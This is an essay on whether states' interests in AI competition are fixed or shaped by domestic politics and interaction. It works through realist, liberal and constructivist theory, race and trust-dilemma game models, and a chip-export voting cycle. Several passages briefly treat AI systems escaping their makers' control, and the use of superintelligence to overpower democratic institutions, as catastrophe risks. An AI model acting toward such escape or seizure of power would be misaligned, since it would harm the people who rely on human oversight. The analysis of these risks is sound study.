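# Fixed or Contingent: How States Form Their Interests in AI Competition

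## What a state's interest in AI means, and the two views of it

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) by funding it, guarding it and trying to slow down the countries they regard as rivals. Most writing about this competition concerns the United States and China, and much of it describes a whole country as wanting something, as in "China wants to win the AI race". Such statements leave open who wants this and whether that could change.

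One view models each state as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with a fixed ranking of outcomes. The other holds that governments form their interests in AI through domestic politics, national identity and dealings with one another. If interests are fixed, diplomacy can change only what each state can do, what it knows and the consequences of its actions. If they can shift, an election, a lobbying campaign or a run of successful talks might also weaken or strengthen a state's reasons for racing.

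As of early December 2026, private companies, mostly American, build the most capable ("frontier") AI models and keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to themselves. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their leading models, which trail the best closed American ones. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Advanced chips are the most contested input, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A US rule further limiting China's access to AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*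 (2026). Trump expects to see Xi for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, the Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reported.

Whether China wants to win at all is in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at cognitive work), though a government that wanted this might keep quiet about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the existing race is between companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. It also quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, according to which the wish to stay ahead of China lay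 behind every move. If the argument and the account are both right, the Biden White House wanted to win but Beijing did not.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives reasons to think the American state is involved in AI competition even if companies are the ones competing. The US government has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, and its ties to such firms may tighten. Rivals may also not distinguish between the companies and the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American capabilities more broadly. A foreign army can thus plan as if a country were one actor, whether or not it is.

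### Three claims inside "fixed"

The idea that states are fixed actors combines three separate claims:

- **Unity:** the state acts as one.
- **Stability:** its aims stay the same over time.
- **Independence:** its aims exist before it deals with other states. Theorists call such aims exogenous, and call aims that arise from the dealings themselves endogenous.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. Unity would fail, for example, if a trade ministry had wanted for thirty years to sell as many chips abroad as possible, while a defence ministry had wanted for just as long to keep advanced technology out of all foreign armies. Both aims would be stable and neither would be a response to a rival's conduct, but the country would have no single ranking of them, so its export rules would depend on which ministry prevailed. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences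 Seriously* (1997), calls states "disaggregated" when their executives, courts or regulators conduct partly separate foreign policies.

In one of Moravcsik's examples, only the stability of the state's interests fails. A new ruling elite, ideologically committed to seizing territory, takes power and raises military spending. This changes what the state wants, even though the state may act as one both before and after, and no foreign government need have done anything to cause the change.

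Where a state's interests come from is a separate question from how long they last and whether the analysis treats the state as a single unit. Alexander Wendt's (1995) account of the Cold War in *Constructing International Politics* is an example. In his account, the rivals distrusted each other because of what they had done to each other, and this distrust led them to define their interests in terms of self-help. Those interests came out of the relationship, yet the pattern lasted some forty years, and Wendt treats states as whole units throughout.

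The claim that American aims change in response to Chinese behaviour needs its own evidence, because proof that American agencies quarrel over chip sales counts only against unity.

### Interest, strategy and belief

Here, "interest" means what the political scientist Jeffry Frieden calls a "preference" in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (1999). An actor's preferences are the way it ranks the possible outcomes of an interaction. Its strategy is its attempt to get as close as it can to the outcome it ranks highest, given what others are likely to do.

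His illustration is a firm that can lobby its government for a quota on imports, for a tariff, or for nothing. A quota is worth 2 to the firm, a tariff 1, and no protection 0. The government likes free trade, mildly dislikes tariffs and hates quotas, but it also dislikes turning constituents down. It would rather grant a tariff than refuse a request, and would rather refuse a request than grant a quota. The firm knows that if it asked for a quota, the government would refuse and it would get 0, the same as if it had asked for nothing. The firm therefore asks for a tariff and gets 1. An observer who saw only the request and the resulting law would wrongly infer that both sides wanted tariffs, when the firm preferred a quota and the government preferred no barrier at all.

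An actor's strategy depends on both its interests and its beliefs about how the world works and what others will do. The textbook chapter *Interactions*, published by W. W. Norton, gives an example in which a Chinese ship orders Vietnamese fishermen to leave an area. The fishermen's best response is to stay if they think the ship will back down and to leave if they think it will ram them, though their interests are the same in either case.

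A government that wants to keep its lead in AI might ban chip exports because it believes that its rival cannot make good chips of its own. If it later comes to believe that the ban is speeding up the rival's chip industry, it might lift the ban. Its policy would have reversed, but its ranking of outcomes would be the same, so a changed policy does not prove a changed interest. Frieden's rule is that an analyst must rule out a change in the setting, such as better information or altered bargaining conditions, before attributing a shift in relations between states to a shift in their preferences. He admits to having broken this rule in his own earlier work.

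The same policy can also have different causes. Moravcsik contrasts an elite that wants to expand with a government that raises military spending because an adversary has armed. Spending rises in both cases, but only the elite's increase comes from a new aim. The strongest evidence of a changed interest would be a government that chooses differently from its predecessor despite facing the same rival with the same information and options. Such clean comparisons are rare, so analysts end up arguing about how much of the setting stayed the same.

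One actor's goal is often a means to some larger goal. Frieden's firm wants a quota because it wants the extra income that protection brings, and it wants that income because it wants profit. Each aim counts as a preference in a narrow analysis and as a strategy in a wider one. Similarly, a lead in AI may be the goal for the official who runs a national AI programme, a means to security for the head of government, and a means of staying in power for the ruling party. Whether "China wants to win the AI race" describes an interest therefore depends on how wide the analysis is, and two people can disagree about whether the interest has changed simply because one is using a wider analysis than the other.

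Suppose a government ranks four possible outcomes: it leads, it draws level with its rival, the rival leads, or nobody builds superintelligence. A government that used to rank its own lead first and now ranks "nobody builds it" first has changed its interest. One that still ranks its own lead first, but signs a pause because it has concluded that it would lose, has changed only its strategy. Both would sign the same treaty, but they would behave differently if winning began to look possible again.

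Writers also use "interest" to mean what would benefit a country, whatever its government wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses the word this way when it concludes that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. That can be true even if both governments rank winning the race above restraint.

Analysts can't observe a ranking directly, and Frieden lists three ways to establish one: assume it, infer it from evidence about the actor, or deduce it from a prior theory. He favours deduction but concedes that few theories can be used to deduce what a whole nation wants, so analysts usually have to start from firms, groups and individuals. The three schools below differ largely in where they start.

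### Realism, liberal theory and constructivism

Realism is the family of theories in which states seek security or power because no authority stands above them. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces fellow realist Kenneth Waltz's version to two assumptions: states are the key actors in a system without a higher authority, and their primary motive is to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. States protect their relative power because threats can appear without warning and help is uncertain. AI could transform both economic and military strength, so states may race for it out of necessity, without any desire to dominate. As Frieden reads them, most realists likewise treat the pursuit of power as a strategy that the international system forces on states. He points out that when this pressure is strong enough to make every state do the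 same thing, differences in what states want become irrelevant. A major power that had the means to race and openly declined would be hard for this strong version of the argument to explain.

In international relations, liberal theory is a claim about where states' interests come from and is unconnected to any party's programme. For Moravcsik, the state is a representative institution that coalitions of domestic groups capture and recapture, and officials define its preferences on behalf of the groups it represents. He applies this to dictatorships as well as democracies, since every government represents some people more fully than others and, in the extreme case, might represent one tyrant. A liberal analyst of AI policy would therefore ask which companies, agencies and voters influence the government in Washington, and would ask a parallel question about Beijing. Moravcsik still defines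 preferences as prior to, and so independent of, any particular dealings between governments, and he regards "country A changed its preferences in response to an action by country B" as a misuse of the term.

Constructivism rejects that point. Its central claim is that shared ideas and identities shape what states want, and Wendt's version places those ideas chiefly in the relations between states. He accepts that no world government exists, that states have offensive capabilities, that they cannot be certain of one another's intentions, and that they are rational and wish to survive. But he denies that their interests are given in advance. *The Thrust of Wendtian Constructivism*, on the website E-International Relations, quotes his summary, which contrasts his view with theories that derive interests from human nature or from domestic politics. He does not think this makes the world friendlier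 than realists suppose, because states can learn enmity from interaction as easily as trust.

The contingent view of state interests is thus really two views, which disagree with each other about independence.

| | Does the state act as one? | Do its aims stay stable? | Do they exist before it deals with other states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, by assumption | Yes: survival comes first | Yes |
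| Liberal theory (Moravcsik) | Sometimes; it depends on institutions | Only while the same groups prevail | Yes, though foreign markets and ideas can influence the groups |
| Constructivism (Wendt) | Generally yes | For as long as states keep acting on the same shared understandings | No |

If American aims shifted after an election while China did nothing new, that would support liberal theory but not Wendt's account. If they shifted because years of Chinese reassurance had changed how Americans saw China, that would support Wendt's account and make Moravcsik's definition harder to defend.

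Theorists who assume fixed interests often claim less than their critics suppose. In *A Strategic-Choice Approach*, David Lake and Robert Powell defend the assumption as a bet about method. The researcher holds preferences constant for one round of interaction, varies something else, and sees how much of the outcome that explains. Lake and Powell grant that the constructivist picture, in which everything depends on everything else, may well be correct, but they object that it leaves too many unknowns. Just as x + 1 = y has endless solutions, a theory in which identities, interests and behaviour all shape one another can show that other worlds are possible without explaining why this one came about. They add that constructivists doing empirical work usually end up taking something as given too, typically norms. The objection has force against constructivism as a way to make predictions, but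 it gives no reason to think that interests in fact stay fixed, and Lake and Powell do not claim that it does.

The analyst decides how long a round lasts. Frieden allows one to run from the 1870s to the Second World War, as with relations between Britain and Germany, or to cover only the Czech crisis of 1938. A fixed-interest account of AI therefore needs to specify its time span. Assuming that American and Chinese aims stay constant until somebody builds superintelligence is a far larger assumption than assuming they stay constant from one summit to the next.

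## How arms-race models derive behaviour from fixed interests

Most models of an AI race hold each government's aims fixed throughout and work out what a government with those aims would do. This reasoning comes from realism, where it explains why states that want only to survive may still arm against each other.

### From no world government to competition

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions that Wendt also accepts. Two are Waltz's. Mearsheimer told Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006) that he added the other three: offensive military capability, uncertainty about intentions, and rationality.

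Without a world government, a state under attack cannot count on anyone to rescue it, so each state has to see to its own survival. Realists call this condition self-help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains. Other great powers have the weapons to attack, and no state can know that they never will, because intentions are hard to read and may change with the next leader. Survival comes before every other goal, since a state that does not survive can pursue none of them. A rational state therefore won't rely on its rivals' goodwill. Its safety depends on its strength relative to theirs, so it tries to gain strength faster than they do. Its rivals notice, cannot be sure of its motives, and compete in the same way.

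This argument requires that an aggressor be possible, even if none exists. If every state wanted merely to survive, and knew that all the others did too, none would have anything to fear. The argument therefore depends on uncertainty about intentions as much as on the lack of a world government.

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about how much power a state should seek. According to Mearsheimer, Waltz thinks that great powers unite against any state that seeks too much power, so a sensible state seeks only an "appropriate" amount. Mearsheimer thinks it is rational for a state to try to dominate its region. In AI, Waltz's view implies that a government should keep roughly level with its rival, while Mearsheimer's implies that it should seek a commanding lead.

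Mearsheimer cites Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, which all tried to dominate their regions. Waltz can accommodate such cases because he does not assume that states are rational. He claims to explain international outcomes, and leaves the foolish behaviour of particular states to a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer calls this an "escape hatch" and accepts that any state's strategically foolish behaviour counts against his own theory. If racing for AI were the shrewd choice and a government able to race held back, that would be evidence against Mearsheimer's theory, but Waltz could attribute it to foreign policy.

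### One game with two sets of payoffs

Game theory expresses this reasoning in numbers. In the example below, two governments must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers show how much each government values each result, with the row government's payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
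| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a government gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 either way, so the government does not need to guess what its rival will do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A promise of restraint does not help, because a government that believes the promise can get 4 by racing.

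Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its system or because the rival would soon catch up.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to restraint is now restraint, which yields 3, compared with 2 for racing. The best reply to racing is still racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither government gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

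In this second game, a government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. If that probability is p, the average payoff is 3(1 − p) from restraint and 2(1 − p) + p from racing, so restraint is better only if p is below one half. This threshold depends on the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, which is 2 here. If it were 1, a government would hold back as long as p was below two-thirds. If it were 2.9, p would have to be below one in eleven, and a little suspicion would be enough to set off a race.

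The payoff for racing alone can fall from 4 to 2 without a change in either government's interests. A government might always value a controlled lead at 4 and a loss of control at 0. If it comes to think that racing alone carries a 50 per cent risk of losing control, its expected payoff from doing so falls to 2. Restraint becomes its best reply to restraint once it puts that risk above 25 per cent. A government that had stopped wanting to dominate anyone could end up with the same table. The analyst has to get both the payoffs and the reasons for them from outside the model, and the payoffs determine whether the model predicts a race.

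### Hostility as a constant

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents hostility between teams as a separate parameter. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race. When μ is small, a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by choosing a lower safety level.

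A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth more to the team than a rival's win, by e times the safety level. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

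With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to one half, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

Disaster risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. Teams that know they are weak take fewer safety precautions to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to 19 and 23 per cent. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team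 knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But in their model, enmity (e) is the same for every pair of teams and never changes. Neither racing nor a safe outcome affects how hostile the teams are, so the model can show how much hostility matters but not where it comes from. The players are teams, so applying the results to countries means assuming that each country has a single capability and a single level of enmity.

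### Race, deter or hold back

Writers on AI who treat states' interests as fixed have drawn conflicting advice from that assumption. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing. He expects superintelligence to confer a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and compares it to nuclear weapons. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes his case against relying on a treaty. He argues that by the time both governments take artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most cognitive work) seriously enough to worry about its safety, they will also have realised that being months behind could mean being left behind for good. Each could break out of an agreement too easily, and each would fear that the other was about to.

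Aschenbrenner's argument holds even outside the prisoner's dilemma. If both governments would rather hold back together, as in the second table, they will still race if each thinks the other more likely than not to break out. He compares AI arms control to climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem and on which states have done poorly. The argument had some official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

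The forum post quotes another argument for racing, by Hunter Ash. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from firing. Ash argues that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is far above 50 per cent.

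The philosophy teacher replies that the chance of catastrophe needed to make holding back the better choice depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth (1 − q)W − qD and holding back is worth 0, so racing is better only if q is below W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, and Ash's figure is about right. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a government facing a restrained rival is in no danger of losing.

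The forum post infers that cooperation with China should be possible by the AI companies' own estimates, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run such companies, have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. But presidents and party leaders would decide on a treaty, so their estimates of q and D are the ones that matter. They may also value winning more. A commenter on the post suggested that for an individual leader, superintelligence might be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever.

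In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang derive deterrence from realist premises. They expect that a state will sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival closing in on dominance, starting with espionage and cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and warn that an American crash programme would invite such attacks. In the tables, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff of racing alone. Both governments may still want to win, and neither has to trust the other. However, deterrence works only if each can detect the other's project in time, can damage it, and is willing to risk a war over it.

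Katzke and Futerman (2024) also make preventive attack central to their argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they see it as a reason not to race. Like proponents of racing, they assume that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved so suddenly that rivals could not keep up or step in, and if it could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They then argue that these conditions make racing dangerous.

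If superintelligence would end a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a racing state to avoid this, and find fault with each:

- **The rival does not understand what is at stake.** In that case it is not racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, given the energy, buildings and people that it would need.
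- **The rival thinks it can win.** Then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

If spies can steal the research, the leading state loses its lead, and if they cannot, its rival's only remaining option is force. A sudden leap in ability also leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a system able to defeat every army could destroy its own makers if they lost control of it.

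Danger alone does not stop a rational state from racing, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it regards a Chinese success and a loss of control as equally bad, it will build. An agreement could change its decision if it included enough inspection to bring the 20 per cent chance below 10.

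Katzke and Futerman accordingly describe the contest as a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, arranged as their text requires, are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. A government with those payoffs should hold back unless it puts the chance that its rival is racing above eight in nine, compared with one half in the second table above. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing. They also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, though they concede that spreading training over many sites would make this harder. The present arrangement, in which companies build the most advanced models and sell them for general use, would also make it harder.

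A third danger described in *The Manhattan Trap* fits the paper's premises less well. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled an American superintelligence could overpower Congress and the courts, and so destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect. Many Americans would find this a strong argument, but a state that cares only about its survival would have no view on who rules it. The warning therefore depends on an interest that comes from domestic politics.

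### Does a shared danger deter?

Formal models from 2025 and 2026 give different results on whether a greater risk of catastrophe makes states more cautious. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries that choose between steady and accelerated development. The first country to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates comes first with probability x < 0.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller.

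For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter. Accelerating against a steady rival then brings an expected gain of 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate, and if it is 3, they can keep to steady development. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same however large the cost is, because the rival's choice already imposes that cost on both countries and only the prize still depends on its own choice.

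Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which each side decides when to deploy AGI and the loser gets close to nothing. A disaster from deployment would strike both sides whoever caused it, so it appears in both of their payoffs and cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. Tan finds that what he calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss, widens as the disaster grows. He concludes that smaller accidents would not slow the race either.

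The first table above can reproduce both results if we subtract a shared loss, k, from every cell in which anyone races. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that the rival races is below (k − 1)/k. This threshold is 50 per cent at k = 2, 90 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 100. As the danger grows, a government is willing to hold back even when it thinks its rival is more likely to race, which is what Abraham and colleagues find. But once the government is certain that its rival is racing, k does not affect its choice, and Tan assumes that certainty. His result applies to governments that are already certain their rivals are racing, and gives other governments no reason to become certain.

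Tan's two remedies change the payoffs. One makes developers liable for the harm they cause, so that a disaster is worse for the developer that caused it than for its rival. The other makes the winner share the prize, so that losing the race is less bad.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), models a contest in which holding back can be a state's better choice even if its rival is certain to race. Two states choose between racing, which brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which brings none. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two states, the winner's advantage (W, from 0 to 1), how uncertain the technology is (σ), and how bad losing control would be (C, where 1 means that losing control is as bad as winning safely is good).

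For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two states that think losing control is as bad as winning is good will race. If they think it three times as bad, they can both pause, but only if they trust each other to do so. If they think it ten times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does, because the risk of catastrophe depends on who wins. When both race, the risk is 15 per cent. When one pauses, it still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and doing so safely, so the overall risk falls to about 12 per cent.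 By contrast, in Tan's model and in that of Abraham and colleagues, one side's restraint does not reduce the danger created by the other.

When one state has a lead, it may pause while its rival races. With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states behave alike. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful leader. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

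Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perceived cost of losing control (C) is rising, which would bring a pause closer. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics. The two polls they cite on AI as a danger to humanity, from YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos, both date from 2023 and asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend. Most of the official steps they list came from the United States, Britain and South Korea, and are little evidence of how high C is for China. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

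The model also makes it hard to tell a changed interest from a changed situation. Roussel and colleagues define the winner's advantage, W, to include hostility, benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed at which a lead turns into military power. If W fell from 1 to 0.7, a pause would become easier to sustain, but W could have fallen because the two states had grown less hostile or because armies had proved slow to adopt AI. They list as limitations that they treat C as objective and the same for both sides, and that they treat nations as rational actors although elections and party rivalries shape what governments do.

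### The defence of fixed interests, and the missing finish line

Mearsheimer grants that realism, like any simple theory, omits factors that sometimes matter a great deal and cannot explain every case. He prefers it because he thinks it accounts for a reasonably large part of world politics with very few assumptions. Parsimony also helps with prediction. An analyst who holds interests fixed, as Lake and Powell propose, can work out in advance that a smaller advantage for the winner should make restraint easier, and can then look for cases in which it did not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) takes a similarly simple approach, modelling the road to AGI as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China.

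Another defence comes from *Theory of International Politics* (1979), in which Waltz argued that states in the international system suffer if they fail to look after themselves, so the survivors come to act alike over time, whatever they originally wanted. On this view, a government that dislikes the AI race, or has an entirely different national purpose, must still join in or fall behind.

This argument from punishment fits AI poorly. It works best when states have time to suffer, learn and adjust. If superintelligence gives one state a decisive advantage, the punishment comes only once, too late for the losers to learn from it, and until then a government could keep misjudging its position without being punished. If AI brings only gradual gains, mistakes do less harm, and governments have more room to want different things. Waltz acknowledged in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that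 a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumed have changed.

Most of the models also depend on a definite point at which one state wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race stops as soon as one state builds superintelligence, though they note that in reality the loser might continue building its own. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sharp break with existing AI. But the United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on spreading AI widely through its economy. Katzke and Futerman similarly observe that a state might benefit from general-purpose AI that falls short of superintelligence by using it across its economy, even if it had not led its development. If progress were gradual, others could also stay close to the leader.

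If there is no finish line, the payoffs for "winning" and "losing" no longer apply, and what matters is how much each government gains along the way. Abraham and colleagues come closest to modelling this. In a second version of their game, the countries choose again in every round, AGI may or may not arrive, and both earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. With the example figures used above and a shared cost of 1, steady development holds only if it earns each country more per round than accelerating alone would. The difference must be at least 1 if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, but only about 0.05 if the chance is one in twenty.

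Restraint is easier when AGI is distant or its arrival is uncertain, but only if restraint earns more in the meantime. If a country that accelerates alone wins customers and investment that the other loses, steady development does not meet this condition, however remote AGI is. The threat of retaliation can still sustain it. If each country would respond to a single defection by accelerating permanently, and AGI is far enough off, steady development can hold as long as both countries earn more from it than they would from racing each other indefinitely. Abraham and colleagues add that this threat works only if each side can detect what the other is doing.

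A single prize at the end of the race might matter to a whole nation, but the yearly gains during the race from selling chips, signing defence contracts or keeping factories competitive go to particular firms, ministries and regions, which may disagree about how fast the country should race.

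## Whether a government can be modelled as one actor

Firms, ministries and regions that disagree about AI are still subject to one national policy, since a government cannot both sell a chip to a rival and refuse to sell it. A unitary model gives the whole country one ranking of outcomes, but a group may have no consistent ranking even when each of its members does.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

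Suppose three factions in a government have equal influence and decide by majority vote. They can sell a rival country no AI chips (A), only older chips (B) or the latest chips (C).

- **The security faction** ranks them A, B, C. It thinks that every chip sold helps the rival's army and laboratories, so the fewer the better.
- **The market faction** ranks them B, C, A. It wants the rival's companies to go on depending on imported chips. It would rather not hand over the best ones, but it fears a total ban most, because a ban would push the rival to build its own industry.
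- **The all-or-nothing faction** ranks them C, A, B. It believes that only the latest chips would stop buyers from turning to local suppliers. If the government won't sell those, this faction would rather deny everything and slow the rival's AI. Selling older chips seems to it the worst choice, since they help the rival's AI and still leave it with a reason to make better chips itself.

| Vote | For the winner | Against | Winner |
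|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Security, all-or-nothing | Market | A |
| B or C | Security, market | All-or-nothing | B |
| C or A | Market, all-or-nothing | Security | C |

Each faction in a government can have consistent preferences while the government as a whole has no favourite policy. For example, if the options are A, B and C, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

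The result therefore depends on who sets the agenda. If officials vote on A and B first and then put the winner against C, they end up selling the latest chips. If they start with B and C, they deny all sales, and if they start with C and A, they sell older chips. The order still matters when officials look ahead. If C comes last, the security faction can see that A would lose to C, so it votes for B in the first round, and B then beats C. The chair can still get any of the three results, but each requires a different order than it would if officials did not look ahead.

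So a new chair could move the country from denying all chips to selling the best ones, even though nobody had changed their mind or learned anything. Observers abroad might conclude that the national interest had changed, although the country never had a national ranking of the options.

The all-or-nothing faction causes the cycle. The policies lie on a scale from fewest chips sold to most, with B in the middle, and this faction prefers both ends to the middle. If it ranked them C, B, A instead, it would join the market faction in voting for B over A, and the security and market factions would vote for B over C. B would then win whatever the order of the votes. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that whenever every voter has a favourite point on one scale, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, the favourite of the median voter (the one in the middle)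 beats every alternative.

Suppose the government sets a cap on the performance of exported chips, from 0 to 100, and its factions favour 10, 40 and 90. The cap will be 40, the median. If the security faction moves from 10 to 0, the cap stays at 40. If the middle faction moves to 55, so does the cap. If the faction at 90 becomes alarmed and moves to 30, it becomes the median and the cap falls to 30. To an outsider, such a government looks like a single person with a firm view. But its policy can stay the same through large shifts of opinion at the extremes, then change when a few officials in the middle change their minds or lose their jobs.

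Chip policy is often tied to tariffs, minerals and military alliances. When factions weigh several issues at once, there is usually no option that a majority prefers to every other. But governments rarely decide by equal votes. The Trump administration includes both supporters and opponents of selling advanced chips to China, and the president can overrule either side. The cycle shows that a state can lack a national interest, but not how often this happens.

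### Routines and bargains inside a government

Political scientists have studied how governments turn many people's aims into one decision. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most analysts explained the Soviet missiles in Cuba by looking for a goal that would have made placing them there a reasonable choice. He called this approach Model I and added two others. In Model II, what looks like a choice is the output of large organisations following standard procedures. In Model III, it is the outcome of bargaining among officials with different goals and unequal power.

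He illustrated the difference with a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves on a screen. The observer would naturally assume that one player was moving the pieces to win. After several games, the pattern might instead suggest a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or several players who shared control and bargained over each move. With such bargaining, a move by the black rook might help to lose a black knight, with no gain for black, because it left the rook as chief guardian of its side of the board.

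The Soviet Union was building a missile defence while it seemed to be seeking better relations with Washington, which the US president called a paradox. Allison, who took the example from the *New York Times*, argued that this is puzzling only if we assume that one consistent actor chose both policies. A similar puzzle arises with the American rule limiting China's access to AI chips, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An analyst who treats the US government as one actor would look for a purpose, such as putting pressure on Beijing. One using Allison's Model II would check whether the office that writes such rules had reached the end of its timetable, and one using Model III would look for officials who opposed a deal and fought for that date.

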